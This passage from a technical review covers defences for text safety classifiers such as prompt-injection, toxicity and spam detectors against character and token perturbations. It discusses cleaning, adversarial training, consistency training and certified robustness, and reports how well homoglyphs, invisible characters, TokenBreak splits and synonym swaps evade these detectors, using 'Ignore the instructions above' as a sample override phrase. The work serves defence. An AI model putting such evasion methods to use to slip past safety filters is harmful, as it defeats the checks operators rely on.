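Replacing unknown words with "a" protected the classifier best, although it was not the most accurate way to recover words. In a separate test on heavily misspelled reviews, it got 10.6 percent of words wrong, compared with 6.9 percent for the second network. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity:

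sensitivity = average of (number of different outputs ÷ number of misspellings tried)

An attacker has fewer chances to fool the classifier if misspelling a word produces fewer different outputs from the network that cleans the text. Sensitivity, which measures this variety of outputs, was 30.3 percent when the network left unknown words unchanged, 14.7 percent when it passed them to a second network, and 11.3 percent when it replaced them with "a".

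However, the replacement lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0 to 84.0 percent in a task that asked whether two sentences meant the same, because it changed some correctly spelled names. It could do more harm in a safety classifier. The word "a" is about equally common in positive and negative film reviews, so it does not favour either label. But if "a" replaces a rare slang term that was the main reason to flag a message, the classifier may miss the message.

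The experiment also let the attacker misspell only the inner letters of words with at least four letters. TokenBreak adds a letter to the front of a word, which changes one of the two letters whose position the network relies on.

### Reading the text as an image

A cleaner can avoid handling each kind of character separately by drawing the text as an image and reading it back with optical character recognition (OCR). Characters that leave no trace on the screen then disappear. Boucher and colleagues tried this in 2021 on an English-to-French translation program. The method stopped every attack that used invisible characters, direction controls or backspaces, and most that used homoglyphs. But the OCR software misread some ordinary text, which lowered the program's baseline translation-quality score by 6.2 percent.

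An attacker can also target the OCR software. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, added small combining marks to letters, chosen to make the software misread them. They tested IBM's toxicity detector on text read by Microsoft's TrOCR. The detector's accuracy was 87.6 percent on unaltered comments, under 50 percent with two added marks and 31.8 percent with five. People could still understand the text. In a survey of 194 people, at least 93.8 percent correctly judged each of six comments that the system had got wrong.

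The researchers recommend deleting combining marks before drawing the text. NFKC merges many marks with their letters, so a cleaner that runs after NFKC has to split accented letters again to find all the marks. Deleting the marks also changes meaning in many languages. In Spanish, "papá" ("dad") becomes "papa" ("potato").

### TokenBreak's defence

Schulz and colleagues proposed a defence against TokenBreak that changes the tokens but not the text. A Unigram tokenizer splits the text first, so "slottery" becomes s + lottery. If the classifier's vocabulary contains a token, the classifier receives it unchanged. Otherwise, the classifier's own tokenizer splits it further. The defence doesn't require replacing or retraining the classifier. The table shows TokenBreak's success rate with and without the defence.

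| Task | Tokenizer | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Byte-pair | 2.09% | 0% |
| Prompt injection | WordPiece | 11.90% | 0.17% |
| Spam | Byte-pair | 4.28% | 4.08% |
| Spam | WordPiece | 78.93% | 29.74% |
| Toxic comments | Byte-pair | 25.26% | 18.88% |
| Toxic comments | WordPiece | 76.05% | 22.93% |

The average fell from 33.09 to 12.63 percent, mostly because the WordPiece classifiers improved. For the byte-pair spam filter, the defence prevented only two of the 42 attacks that had succeeded without it. The WordPiece spam filter still missed 295 of the 992 messages it had caught before the attack.

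The test covered only texts that the classifiers were meant to flag. The defence gives a classifier combinations of tokens that it did not normally receive in training, which might also make it flag harmless text more often. Schulz and colleagues did not measure that.

### What happens to false alarms?

The clearest recent measurements of both detection and false alarms are of detectors of AI-written text, not safety classifiers. A false alarm here is a human-written text that the detector labels as AI-written.

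Cleaning can reduce false alarms as well as misses. Shill and Nandi set each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 1 percent of unaltered human writing. After they inserted invisible characters, one detector flagged 98.5 percent of the human-written documents. Cleaning brought that rate down to 1.0 percent and restored 97 percent of the altered documents exactly.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares cleaning the training data, the test data, both or neither. The table shows how much AI-written text its detector caught at a 1 percent false-positive rate, averaged over many kinds of alteration.

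| Training data | Test texts not cleaned | Test texts cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Not cleaned | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Cleaned | 79.48% | 94.52% |

Cleaning the test texts helped in both cases, but cleaning the training data did not, because it removed altered examples that the detector could learn from. Training on uncleaned text and cleaning each new text before classifying it worked best.

The paper's summary reports a larger gain, with detection rising to 96.98 percent from 11.05 percent for text with homoglyphs and 1.12 percent for text with invisible characters. Those low starting figures seem to come from a detector trained on cleaned text. The detector trained on uncleaned text caught 93.78 percent overall, which it could not have done if it had missed nearly everything in two of twelve equally common kinds of alteration. Cleaning helps much less when a detector has already trained on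 altered text. It also made a difference only for homoglyphs and invisible characters.

Cleaners may also fail on characters that their designers did not expect. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested this on Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses one of several labels. They wrote a cleaner for one set of attacks, which included Cyrillic lookalikes and zero-width spaces. Then, without changing its code, they tested it on new attacks, which included Greek lookalikes, soft hyphens and added accents.

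Without cleaning, the new character changes made a version of Laya lose 34.9 percent of its correct answers. With the fixed cleaner, it still lost 23.7 percent. A broader cleaner reduced the loss to 1.5 percent, but Khan and P wrote that one with the full list of attacks in mind. So a cleaner can work very well against known changes, but that is weak evidence of how it will handle others.

Basic normalisation rarely slows processing enough to justify leaving it out. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections in web pages, Unicode normalisation added less than 0.5 percent to the processing time. More thorough cleaning added 3.1 percent and stopped more attacks.

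### One text for both readers

The classifier and the language model should receive the same cleaned text. Otherwise, cleaning can create the kind of mismatch that attackers exploit. For example, the emoji method that Hackett and colleagues tested hides a message in invisible characters attached to an emoji. If a cleaner deletes those characters only from the classifier's copy, the classifier receives a harmless emoji while the language model still receives the hidden message. Giving both the cleaned text keeps the message from reaching the language model.

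Checking the original text while acting on the cleaned version is also unsafe. In the robot study, one defence replaced each instruction with the most similar command on an approved list, which could be the wrong command. The robot carried out the replacement, while a filter still judged the original instruction.

If the language model is also given the cleaned text, it receives any mistakes the cleaner made. A user who asks for help with a Persian letter or a Python program may then get a poor answer because the cleaner damaged the text, which is a good reason to change as little as possible.

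Repairing a text makes sense when there is one obvious original, as with full-width letters, but rejecting it is safer when the cleaner would have to guess or when a character has no legitimate use in that setting. Boucher and colleagues suspect that few applications need to accept backspace characters, and suggest that a system could give a warning when it finds one. A field for usernames or product codes can accept a short list of characters and refuse everything else.

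The same policy would be a mistake for a public chatbot because it would turn away people who write in Persian or Sinhala and people who unknowingly copied a soft hyphen from a document. A narrower rule can avoid most of this. For display names in email addresses, the Unicode Consortium allows mixed scripts and emoji but forbids more than four combining marks in a row or the same mark twice in a row. This blocks letters covered in marks without rejecting ordinary accents.

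### Why word substitution survives

None of these steps can undo a word substitution, because there is no error to correct. When "Spotless" replaces "Perfect" in the earlier film review, every word is still correctly spelled in ordinary letters. Restoring the original would require knowing which word "Spotless" replaced.

Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms, and cleaning restored none of the documents. Similarity to the original text was 0.689 before cleaning and 0.688 afterward. One detector, Binoculars, caught 74 percent of AI-written text before the substitutions and 30 percent after them. Detection fell much less for the study's two trained classifiers.

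A cleaner could replace every group of synonyms with a single word, but this would erase differences that matter, such as the one between "funny" and "laughable". Shill and Nandi tried a more flexible approach, using a program to paraphrase each document before the detector scored it. This made detection worse, and one detector's AUROC on unaltered text fell from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphrases had replaced the style it relied on. A safety classifier should depend more on meaning than on style, so paraphrasing might harm it less, but a paraphrase that softens a request could hide the reason to flag it.

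## Can a classifier be trained to resist perturbations?

Training can make a classifier much more resistant to the kinds of perturbation it was trained on, but the gains often don't carry over to other kinds. Because training changes the classifier rather than the text, it could also help against word substitution, which no text cleaner can undo.

### Training on the worst allowed change

Ordinary training minimises the loss, a measure of error, averaged over the training texts. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Adversarial training looks for the change to each text that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed text:

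minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights, y is the correct label for the text x, and L is the loss. B(x) is the set of allowed versions of x, for example all versions with up to five homoglyphs.

A cheaper method adds random changes, which replaces the maximum with an average:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ average over random x′ in B(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

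Suppose an attacker can choose from ten changes. Nine of them leave the classifier's probability for the correct label at 0.95, a loss of 0.05, and the tenth lowers it to 0.05, a loss of 3.0. The average loss is about 0.35, but the worst is 3.0. Random training would try the damaging change a tenth of the time, while adversarial training would use it every time. If only one change in a million fooled the classifier, random training would almost never include it, but an attacker who searched might find it.

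The change that most misleads the classifier is hard to find. In a text of 200 letters, each with one lookalike, there are about 2.5 billion ways to replace exactly five. Developers have to rely on a search that may miss the worst change, and to repeat it as training updates the weights.

To save time, developers can shift the word vectors slightly during training, in the direction that raises the loss, instead of changing any words. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) reports that this made classifiers only marginally more robust, and that adding texts with character noise helped further. A slight shift in a vector probably imitates an odd character poorly, because an odd character can replace one token with several unrelated ones.

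### Why the gains may not carry over

Adversarial training directly reduces the loss only on the changes it includes. If a Cyrillic letter produces a token that never occurs in the training data, training on text with added spaces doesn't adjust that token's vector. That training can still help indirectly by teaching the classifier to use more of the text.

Salman and colleagues trained one version of their BERT spam filter on a single attack that inserts characters, and another on the full set of attacks. The single-attack version was at most 2.3 percentage points behind the other on five related attacks, and 4.0 points behind on an attack that reorders text. On homoglyphs, training on the single attack raised the filter's score from 41.3 to 79.7 percent, but it was still 19.8 points behind.

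Khan and P had less success with character changes. They trained several versions of Laya with 761 extra examples and compared them with a version trained on unaltered copies of the same examples. Training on character noise lowered that attack's success rate by only 5.8 points, and the rate for new Unicode changes by 3.7. Training on another attack, which adds a sentence naming one of the possible labels, protected Laya against other added sentences almost as well as against the ones in training. One likely reason is that the added sentences share a pattern, while noise breaks every word differently, so a few hundred examples cannot cover all the variations.

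*Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, also found that training on a kind of change may not be enough. The training data included homoglyphs and digits in place of letters, but both were still among the classifier's main weaknesses.

Even a small mismatch between the text changes used in training and those used in testing can matter. Oblakov and colleagues trained an early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro on Russian typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Their training program and their test converted six letters differently, so the test contained substitutions that were absent from the training data. The classifier improved after they corrected the mismatch and rebalanced the training data, but they cannot say how much each step contributed.

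They also found that, over successive rounds of training, reducing misses on altered text repeatedly increased false alarms on it, and vice versa. The final version made 971 errors on the Russian test, 500 of which were false alarms on altered harmless requests.

A high score on familiar changes is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will resist unfamiliar ones. Shire and Kim trained two neural detectors that caught about 99 percent of 405 disguised attacks, but the training data included the same three kinds of disguise. Defences also often do worse against attackers who adapt to them. *WARD* (2026) found that existing guard models failed more often as such attackers got more attempts.

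### Retraining a detector to ignore trigger words

Li and Liu designed InjecGuard's training to reduce false alarms, not to resist perturbations. It is relevant here because it tries to remove the reliance on keywords that perturbations may exploit. The method has four steps:

1. Train a DeBERTa detector in the ordinary way. The data came mainly from 20 public collections and comprised 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 attacks.
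2. Give the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be a prompt injection, so any token that it flags reveals a bias.
3. Have GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless texts that contain one, two or three of the flagged tokens.
4. Add these texts to the training data and train a new detector from scratch.

The toy classifier from the section on shortcuts starts at −2 and adds 4 for "ignore" and 1 for "instructions", so it would flag "ignore" alone but not "instructions" alone. The new harmless texts would therefore contain "ignore", and training on them would reduce that word's weight.

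Li and Liu tested the method with and without 435 additional attacks written in formats rare in the public collections, such as emails and spreadsheets. The trigger-word texts in the table are those in NotInject.

| Training data | Trigger-word texts passed | Ordinary harmless texts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections | 75.22% | 78.53% | 70.17% |
| With rare formats | 64.31% | 81.36% | 75.95% |
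| With harmless trigger-word texts | 89.38% | 84.73% | 71.57% |
| With both | 87.32% | 85.74% | 77.39% |

Training on the attacks in rare formats helped the detector catch more attacks but made it more sensitive to trigger words. Adding the harmless texts more than reversed that increase in sensitivity. The detector also passed a larger share of ordinary harmless texts and caught slightly more attacks.

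Training from scratch made a large difference. When Li and Liu continued to train the existing detector instead, its pass rate on trigger-word texts rose only from 64.31 to 68.14 percent. In their tests, an earlier method for reducing shortcuts raised the pass rate to 86.73 percent, nearly as high as their own method did, but the share of attacks caught fell from 75.95 to 65.53 percent.

The trigger-word result may overstate the detector's improvement, because GPT-4o mini wrote both the added training texts and the NotInject test from the same kind of prompt. The detector could have learned to recognise that style of text as harmless. Shire and Kim found a similar problem when they added difficult harmless examples to their own training data. False alarms almost disappeared on test texts written for the purpose, but many remained on prompts from public collections. InjecGuard also improved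 on ordinary harmless texts from other sources, which suggests that style explains only part of its gain.

### Does less trigger-word bias help against perturbations?

Whether a detector that relies less on trigger words is harder to fool depends on what it learns to use instead. Suppose that retraining lowers the toy classifier's weight for "ignore" from 4 to 1.5. In one version nothing else changes, while in the other the classifier also learns to recognise a command addressed to the language model, which adds 2 to the score. The table gives the probability of an attack, assuming that the classifier can still recognise the command when one word is hidden.

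| Text | Original | Lower weight only | Lower weight and new feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I ignore this warning?" | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| "Ignore the instructions above" | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| The same attack, with "ignore" hidden | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| The same attack, with "instructions" hidden | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.82 |

Both versions stop flagging the programmer's question. But lowering the weight alone makes the classifier easier to fool, because it now misses the attack if either word is hidden. The version with the new feature still flags the attack in both cases.

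InjecGuard caught slightly more attacks after retraining, which suggests that it learned to use other features in place of the trigger words. But those attacks were unaltered, so the result does not show how well it would detect attacks with broken or substituted words. The single-token check is also limited to tokens that raise the score too much, whereas an attacker wants tokens that lower it or fail to raise it.

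Evidence from other detectors is not encouraging, since a low false-alarm rate does not imply resistance to perturbations. Prompt Guard raised far more false alarms than ProtectAI v2 on texts containing trigger words, but it was much harder to fool with word-level changes, perhaps because it flags most text of any kind.

### Classifiers that model the whole text

A generative classifier is another way to reduce reliance on shortcuts. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the text given each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

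p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) uses a small language model as its generative classifier for text. During training, the model receives a label before each text and learns to predict the text's tokens. To classify a new text, the program runs the model once with each label and picks the label that makes the text most probable.

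A generative classifier should learn fewer shortcuts than an ordinary classifier because of what it is trained to predict. Once an ordinary classifier can predict a text's label from the word "ignore", it learns little more from that text. A generative classifier still has to predict all the other words, so it keeps learning about them.

The researchers tested the idea on four collections of images and one of comments, which the classifier had to sort into toxic and harmless. For the comments, they measured accuracy overall and in the worst group, the kind of comment on which a classifier did worst, which might be harmless comments that mention a particular religion. The generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 61.4 percent, compared with 53.3 percent for an ordinary classifier, but its overall accuracy was 79.8 percent, compared with 90.6. Rebalancing the training data, a simpler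 remedy, gave 58.1 percent in the worst group and 90.1 percent overall.

The image results were stronger. On one collection of bird photographs, the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 79.4 percent, compared with 32.2 percent for the ordinary one, and it was also more accurate overall. For text, the evidence is that generative classifiers can rely less on shortcuts but are considerably less accurate.

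These tests changed the mix of examples, not the spelling of words, so resistance to character injection is a separate question. The mathematics suggests it could go either way. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, the classifier compares the labels by adding up, for each token,

log p(token | earlier tokens, attack) − log p(token | earlier tokens, harmless)

If a strange token is equally improbable under both labels, it contributes zero, and the other tokens determine the label. But if the model gives it a probability of 0.0000001 under "attack" and 0.00001 under "harmless", perhaps because it occurred in a few harmless training texts, it contributes −4.6, which could outweigh several suspicious words.

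### Training on varied splits

Developers can also train a model on the same text split into tokens in many ways, so that its training includes broken words. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model and multiple-choice questions about words, such as which letters they contain.

The simplest way to vary the splits is to repeatedly replace a token with two shorter ones. This favours some splits and misses others. For example, it cannot split "revolution" into re + vol + ution if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. The researchers therefore also tried choosing with equal probability among all the splits with a given number of extra tokens.

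A model trained only on the usual splits answered 94.0 percent of the test questions correctly with those splits and 64.2 percent with random splits. Models trained on the evenly chosen splits got between 93.8 and 96.2 percent right with the usual splits. With random splits, they lost at most 4.8 points, and the one trained on the most heavily split text gained 2.8 points. That gain may be specific to this task, since smaller pieces reveal more about a word's letters.

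The researchers then searched for the splits that lowered accuracy the most. Accuracy fell to 6.1 percent for the model trained on the usual splits, and to 69.6 percent for one trained on splits chosen evenly at random. Training on random splits had almost eliminated the harm they caused, but an attacker who could choose the splits would still have caused many errors.

### Consistency training

Wolf and colleagues trained language models to behave the same way no matter how their prompts were split. Their method, consistency training, uses a fixed reference copy of a model and a student copy that learns.

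1. The reference receives a prompt in its usual split and writes a reply of up to 128 tokens.
2. A program draws eight random splits of the same prompt, which average 3.62 times as many tokens.
3. The student receives each version of the prompt, followed by the reference's reply. At every position in the reply, the program compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token.
4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the difference for the usual split and for the two random splits where it is largest.

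In the main version, the difference for a split t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the positions in the reply:

d(t) = Σ p_ref(v) log( p_ref(v) / p_student(v) )

The sum also covers every possible next token v, and d is zero when the two copies agree. The loss is (d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3, where d₀ is the difference for the usual split, and d₁ and d₂ are the two largest differences among the other eight splits.

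The method needs no safety labels, because the reference model already refuses harmful requests in their usual split and the student learns to do the same for the other splits. Selecting the two worst splits makes the method partly adversarial, but the selection mainly saved computation, since training on all nine versions equally gave the same attack success rate of 2.0 percent.

### Why only the prompt's split should vary

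Wolf and colleagues proved that varying how the prompt is split during training does not change the best possible model or its loss. Let Z be the prompt's text and X the reply's text. The lowest average loss any model can reach in predicting the reply is H(X | Z), the uncertainty about the reply that remains when the prompt is known.

If a program chooses a split at random, using only the prompt's text, the split adds no information about the reply. It also removes none, because the tokens still spell the same text. The minimum loss is therefore still H(X | Z). A model reaches this minimum by making the best possible predictions for the usual split and the same predictions for every other split.

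Varying the reply's split does raise the minimum, because the model then has to predict how the program will split each word:

minimum loss = H(X | Z) + H(split | X)

If the tokenizer randomly leaves "lottery" whole half the time and splits it into lot + tery the other half, no model can predict which will come next. This adds one bit of unavoidable loss each time the word occurs. It also trains the model to produce unusual splits. In one experiment of this kind, 42 percent of the model's output tokens departed from the usual split, compared with less than 0.1 percent when the splits varied only in the prompt.

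The proof applies to the best possible model, given unlimited data. It does not guarantee that a short period of extra training will preserve a real model's other abilities, and in practice those abilities got worse.

### How well consistency training worked

The table shows the main version's results on three models. The attack searches for a split that makes the model comply with a harmful request, and the researchers ran a new search on each trained model. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval).

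| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Knowledge | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 40.0% | 2.0% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.0% | 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 38.5% | 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |

The two smaller models' scores fell sharply, especially for following instructions. Another version of the method, which matched the copies' internal activity at the end of the prompt, lowered Gemma's attack success rate further, to 4.0 percent, but also lowered its mathematics score by 54.1 points.

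The choice of training prompts mattered as much as the splits. Training on harmless prompts alone lowered the attack success rate on OLMo 2 only from 0.400 to 0.315, even though it removed about three quarters of the difference in final-layer activity between the usual and unusual splits of harmful prompts. The model evidently learned to process unusual splits more normally, but it also needed training in refusing harmful requests split that way.

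Training only on harmful prompts made OLMo 2 refuse 46.5 percent of ordinary harmless instructions. Training on the mixture barely changed its refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound alarming, from 6.5 to 6.8 percent, but raised Llama 3.2's rate from 6.0 to 19.0 percent.

Extra splits did not make up for a smaller variety of prompts either. When the researchers trained Llama 3.2 on an eighth of the prompts, with eight times as many splits of each, attacks succeeded in 20.6 percent of attempts, compared with 2.2 percent for the model trained on the full set.

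The benefit carried over to some other attacks but not others. With eight random character substitutions in each request, the share of unsafe replies from OLMo 2 fell from 19.5 percent to zero. Against an attack that searches for up to 20 damaging substitutions, the success rate fell only from 50.0 to 41.6 percent. The success rate of an attack that appends a string of misleading tokens rose from 65.5 to 81.6 percent, although the same training made Llama 3.2 more resistant to it.

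### What carries over to classifiers

Both studies concern language models, but part of the theory applies directly to classifiers. A classifier predicts a label, and splitting a text differently does not change the text's correct label, so a developer can train on many splits of each text without introducing wrong labels. This training does not make the classifier slower to run.

The guarantee does not cover perturbations that change the text itself. Replacing "funny" with "laughable" may change the correct label, and heavy character changes may make the text unrecognisable. Someone has to check that the original label is still correct after such changes.

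People who type messages cannot choose how their words are split, so training on varied splits is useful only if it helps the classifier handle the fragments that real character changes produce. OLMo 2's results with random substitutions suggest that it can, but the results with chosen substitutions suggest that the protection is limited. A small classifier may also be worse than a language model at learning to reassemble broken words.

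The lesson about training prompts probably does apply to classifiers. The training data should include altered attacks, so that the classifier learns to flag them, and altered harmless texts, so that it doesn't learn to flag text just for looking odd.

Direct evidence from a simple classifier is fairly encouraging. *Latent Undertow* (2026) retrained a probe on prompts with random combinations of typing errors, changed capitals and altered punctuation near the end. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the retrained probe caught between 93.8 and 98.0 percent of the texts it was meant to flag, depending on the type of change. The probe had been trained on all of these types of change.

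### Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer

For Prompt Guard 2, Meta changed the tokenizer as well as the training. The modified tokenizer is meant to resist attacks that break up tokens or insert spaces, according to the model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. Meta's documentation page, *PromptGuard 2*, calls the change a "tokenization fix". Neither document explains how the change works or reports a separate test of it.

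The model card does report a large overall improvement. On Meta's private set of jailbreaks, the second Prompt Guard caught 97.5 percent of English attacks at a 1 percent false-positive rate, up from 21.2 percent for the first. Meta attributes this to a new loss function, which penalises extreme scores on harmless training prompts, not to the tokenizer. It also warns that attackers may develop ways to evade the detector.

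Prompt Guard 2 did much worse in Shire and Kim's tests, catching 36.9 percent of the attacks in their ordinary test and 32.4 percent of attacks disguised with digits, homoglyphs or invisible characters. Much of the gap from Meta's figure may be because Meta designed the detector to flag only explicit attempts to override instructions, while Shire and Kim included several other kinds of attack. The small drop for disguised attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because the two sets contained different mixes of attacks and the detector missed most of the attacks in both.

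Chester's altered prompts, described earlier, test the tokenizer more directly. They got past the detector even though its tokenizer ignores inserted spaces.

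## Can resistance to small changes be proved?

Researchers can prove that a classifier resists every change within a stated limit, but for text the limits so far are small, often a few words. Testing cannot prove such resistance, because an attack that nobody tried might still work.

A robustness certificate is a proof that no permitted change can alter a classifier's decision on a given text. If N(x) is the set of permitted versions of the text x, the certificate guarantees that

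f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x)

The limit is often an edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. The distance from "lottery" to "slottery" is one character. Researchers can also count edits in words or bytes.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) notes that the share of texts with certificates is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst permitted changes, while the share still classified correctly after an attack is an upper bound. Suppose a classifier labels 100 texts correctly, 40 of them have certificates, and an attack within the same limit succeeds on 30. Then between 40 and 70 of the texts would keep their correct label under every permitted change.

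A certificate guarantees that changes within the limit won't alter the decision, but not that the decision is right. A classifier that flagged every text could be certified for any limit. In that study, two of three copies of one network gave every text the same label after extra training. They had learned nothing useful, but their certified accuracy equalled their ordinary accuracy.

### Voting after random deletion

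Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, introduced a method that can produce certificates for any classifier:

1. Delete each character of the text with probability p.
2. Classify what remains.
3. Repeat this many times and take the label with the most votes.

Suppose the correct label wins a share m of the votes on the original text, and an attacker then inserts r characters. In each run, the chance that random deletion removes all r of them is p multiplied by itself r times, or p^r. When that happens, the remainder has the same distribution as if the attacker had never touched the text, so the correct label wins a share m of those runs. Even if it loses all the others,

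share of votes after the attack ≥ m × p^r

With two labels, the correct one wins if it gets more than half the votes. For m = 0.99 and p = 0.9, its guaranteed share is 0.526 after six insertions and 0.474 after seven. The certificate therefore covers the insertion of any six characters in any positions, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier.

At a deletion rate of p = 0.3, a single insertion lowers the guaranteed share to 0.297, so the method needs a higher rate. To cover six insertions, the classifier has to work on text with nine tenths of its characters missing. Only about three of the 29 characters in "Ignore the instructions above", counting spaces, would remain. Developers have to train the classifier on such fragments, because one trained on whole texts usually does badly on them.

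The guarantee is slightly weaker for replacements. Random deletion removes all r replaced characters with probability p^r, and the remaining text is then the same for the original and altered versions. But the wrong label received a share 1 − m of the votes on the original, and all of those votes might come from these runs. The correct label is therefore guaranteed only a share p^r − (1 − m) of the votes on the altered text. With m = 0.9 and p = 0.9, the certificate covers five insertions but four replacements. Huang and colleagues proved that the formula for replacements also holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements.

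A text of n characters has 2^n possible deletions, which is too many to check. The software therefore estimates m from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95 percent.

### What a larger limit costs

Even if the classifier wins every vote on the original text, p^r has to stay above 0.5. For high deletion rates, this limits r to about 0.69/(1 − p). If the method deletes words instead of characters, a text of n words keeps about n(1 − p) of them, so

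words left ≈ 0.69 × n / r

To prove that a classifier resists six changed words in a 230-word text, we must have it work from about 26 words, or from about seven if the proof is to allow for 23 changed words.

Huang and colleagues first tested the method on a detector of malicious software, which reads a program as a sequence of bytes. At deletion rates of 90, 95, 97, 99 and 99.5 percent, the median certificate covered 6, 13, 22, 68 and 137 bytes. These are the largest values the formula allows, except that the last could have been 138, so the limit came from the deletion rate rather than the detector. At 99.5 percent deletion, accuracy was 96.5 percent, compared with 98.9 percent for an ordinary detector. Programs can withstand such heavy deletion because they are long. For example, a 250,000-byte program would still have about 1,250 bytes left.

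The study also suggests letting the detector flag a program on a minority of the votes, which gives larger certificates for malicious programs. Those certificates matter most because an attacker wants malicious programs to pass. With this change, their median certificate rose to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. In the earlier example with m = 0.99 and p = 0.9, flagging any text that gets a tenth of the votes would cover 21 insertions instead of six. A safety classifier could use the same rule, although it might raise more false alarms.

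### Certificates for spam and film reviews

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to ordinary text by deleting whole words. The table shows its results for spam detection and for sorting film reviews, where texts average about 230 words. "Edits covered" is the median number of words an attacker could insert, delete or replace without changing the decision.

| Words deleted | Words left, of 230 | Spam accuracy | Spam edits covered | Review accuracy | Review edits covered |
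|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 98.02% | – | 93.47% | – |
| 50% | 115 | 98.19% | 0 | 94.34% | 0 |
| 80% | 46 | 97.81% | 3 | 89.60% | 1 |
| 90% | 23 | 97.81% | 6 | 88.26% | 2 |
| 95% | 12 | 97.81% | 10 | 85.58% | 3 |
| 99% | 2 | 84.19% | 25 | 68.02% | 6 |

The spam filter lost almost no accuracy with only a dozen words left, probably because signs of spam occur throughout a message. The sentiment of a film review may depend on one adjective, which random deletion usually removes. Deletion also hurts accuracy on short texts. On news items averaging 38 words, deleting 99 percent of the words reduced accuracy to 25.05 percent, no better than guessing among the four topics.

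These certificates cover character injection as well as changes in wording, because altering any number of characters in a word counts as one edit. Splitting "airport" into "air port" counts as two, a replacement and an insertion.

The method takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues classified 1,000 remainders of each text to choose a label and another 4,000 to calculate the certificate. At a 90 percent deletion rate, each remainder is about a tenth of the text's original length, so choosing the label means processing about 100 times as many words as classifying the full text once. An operator could skip the certificates for live messages but would still need the vote, because the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the underlying classifier.

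Voting also helped against attacks that went beyond the certified limits. Under TextFooler, the word-substitution test described earlier, the spam filter's accuracy was 95.45 percent with voting and 36.20 percent without it. For film reviews, the figures were 54.0 and 8.0 percent. The comparison may favour voting, because the researchers counted an attack as a failure if it had not succeeded within ten minutes, and voting slows the classifier, so attacks get fewer tries in that time.

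*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the method, deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, so that a similar number remains. If it keeps 23 words of a 230-word text, it can also keep 23 words of a 1,150-word text, a deletion rate of 98 percent. The maximum number of replacements it could cover then rises from six to 34. Across four tasks, the average certificate grew by more than 50 percent, and accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points.

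### Certificates for synonyms

A limit on edit distance can cover too many changes as well as too few. "Ignore the instructions above" and "Follow the instructions above" differ by one word, so if a classifier flags the first, a certificate covering any one-word change would require it to flag the second too. Synonym certificates avoid this by covering only listed replacements.

Ye, Gong and Liu also used voting in *SAFER* (2020), but they randomly replaced words with synonyms instead of deleting them. Their method needs only a model's outputs, so it works with large pretrained models such as BERT, and they tested it on film and product reviews. *Text-CRS* (2023) limits how far a substitution may move the words' vectors. It also offers certificates for inserted and deleted words, but according to Huang and colleagues in *CERT-ED*, those certificates do not cover even one arbitrary edit in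 a text of more than two words.

Another approach, interval bound propagation, needs no random sampling. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), the program finds the lowest and highest values that each number in a word's vector takes among the permitted synonyms. It then calculates the lowest and highest values that each layer of the network could produce. If the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case, the text gets a certificate. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the method to replaced characters as well as synonyms.

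The calculated worst case may be one that no real word can produce. Suppose a classifier flags a word if the two numbers in its vector add up to more than 0.5. The permitted synonyms have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it flags both. But each number can range from 0 to 1, so the program has to allow for (0, 0), which the classifier would not flag, and it can't issue a certificate. Training a network to do well on these calculated worst cases makes the bounds much tighter.

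A certificate for swaps from a list of synonyms does not cover other changes. If the list for "funny" contains "amusing" and "comical", an attacker can still use "hilarious" or insert an extra word. A longer list covers more attacks, but it may also include words like "laughable" that change the meaning.

### Has anyone certified a safety classifier?

None of these certificates applies to a prompt-injection or jailbreak detector. The closest work on moderation is *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026), which built three toxicity classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. It examined the vectors that each classifier produces just before its decision, instead of limiting changes to a text.

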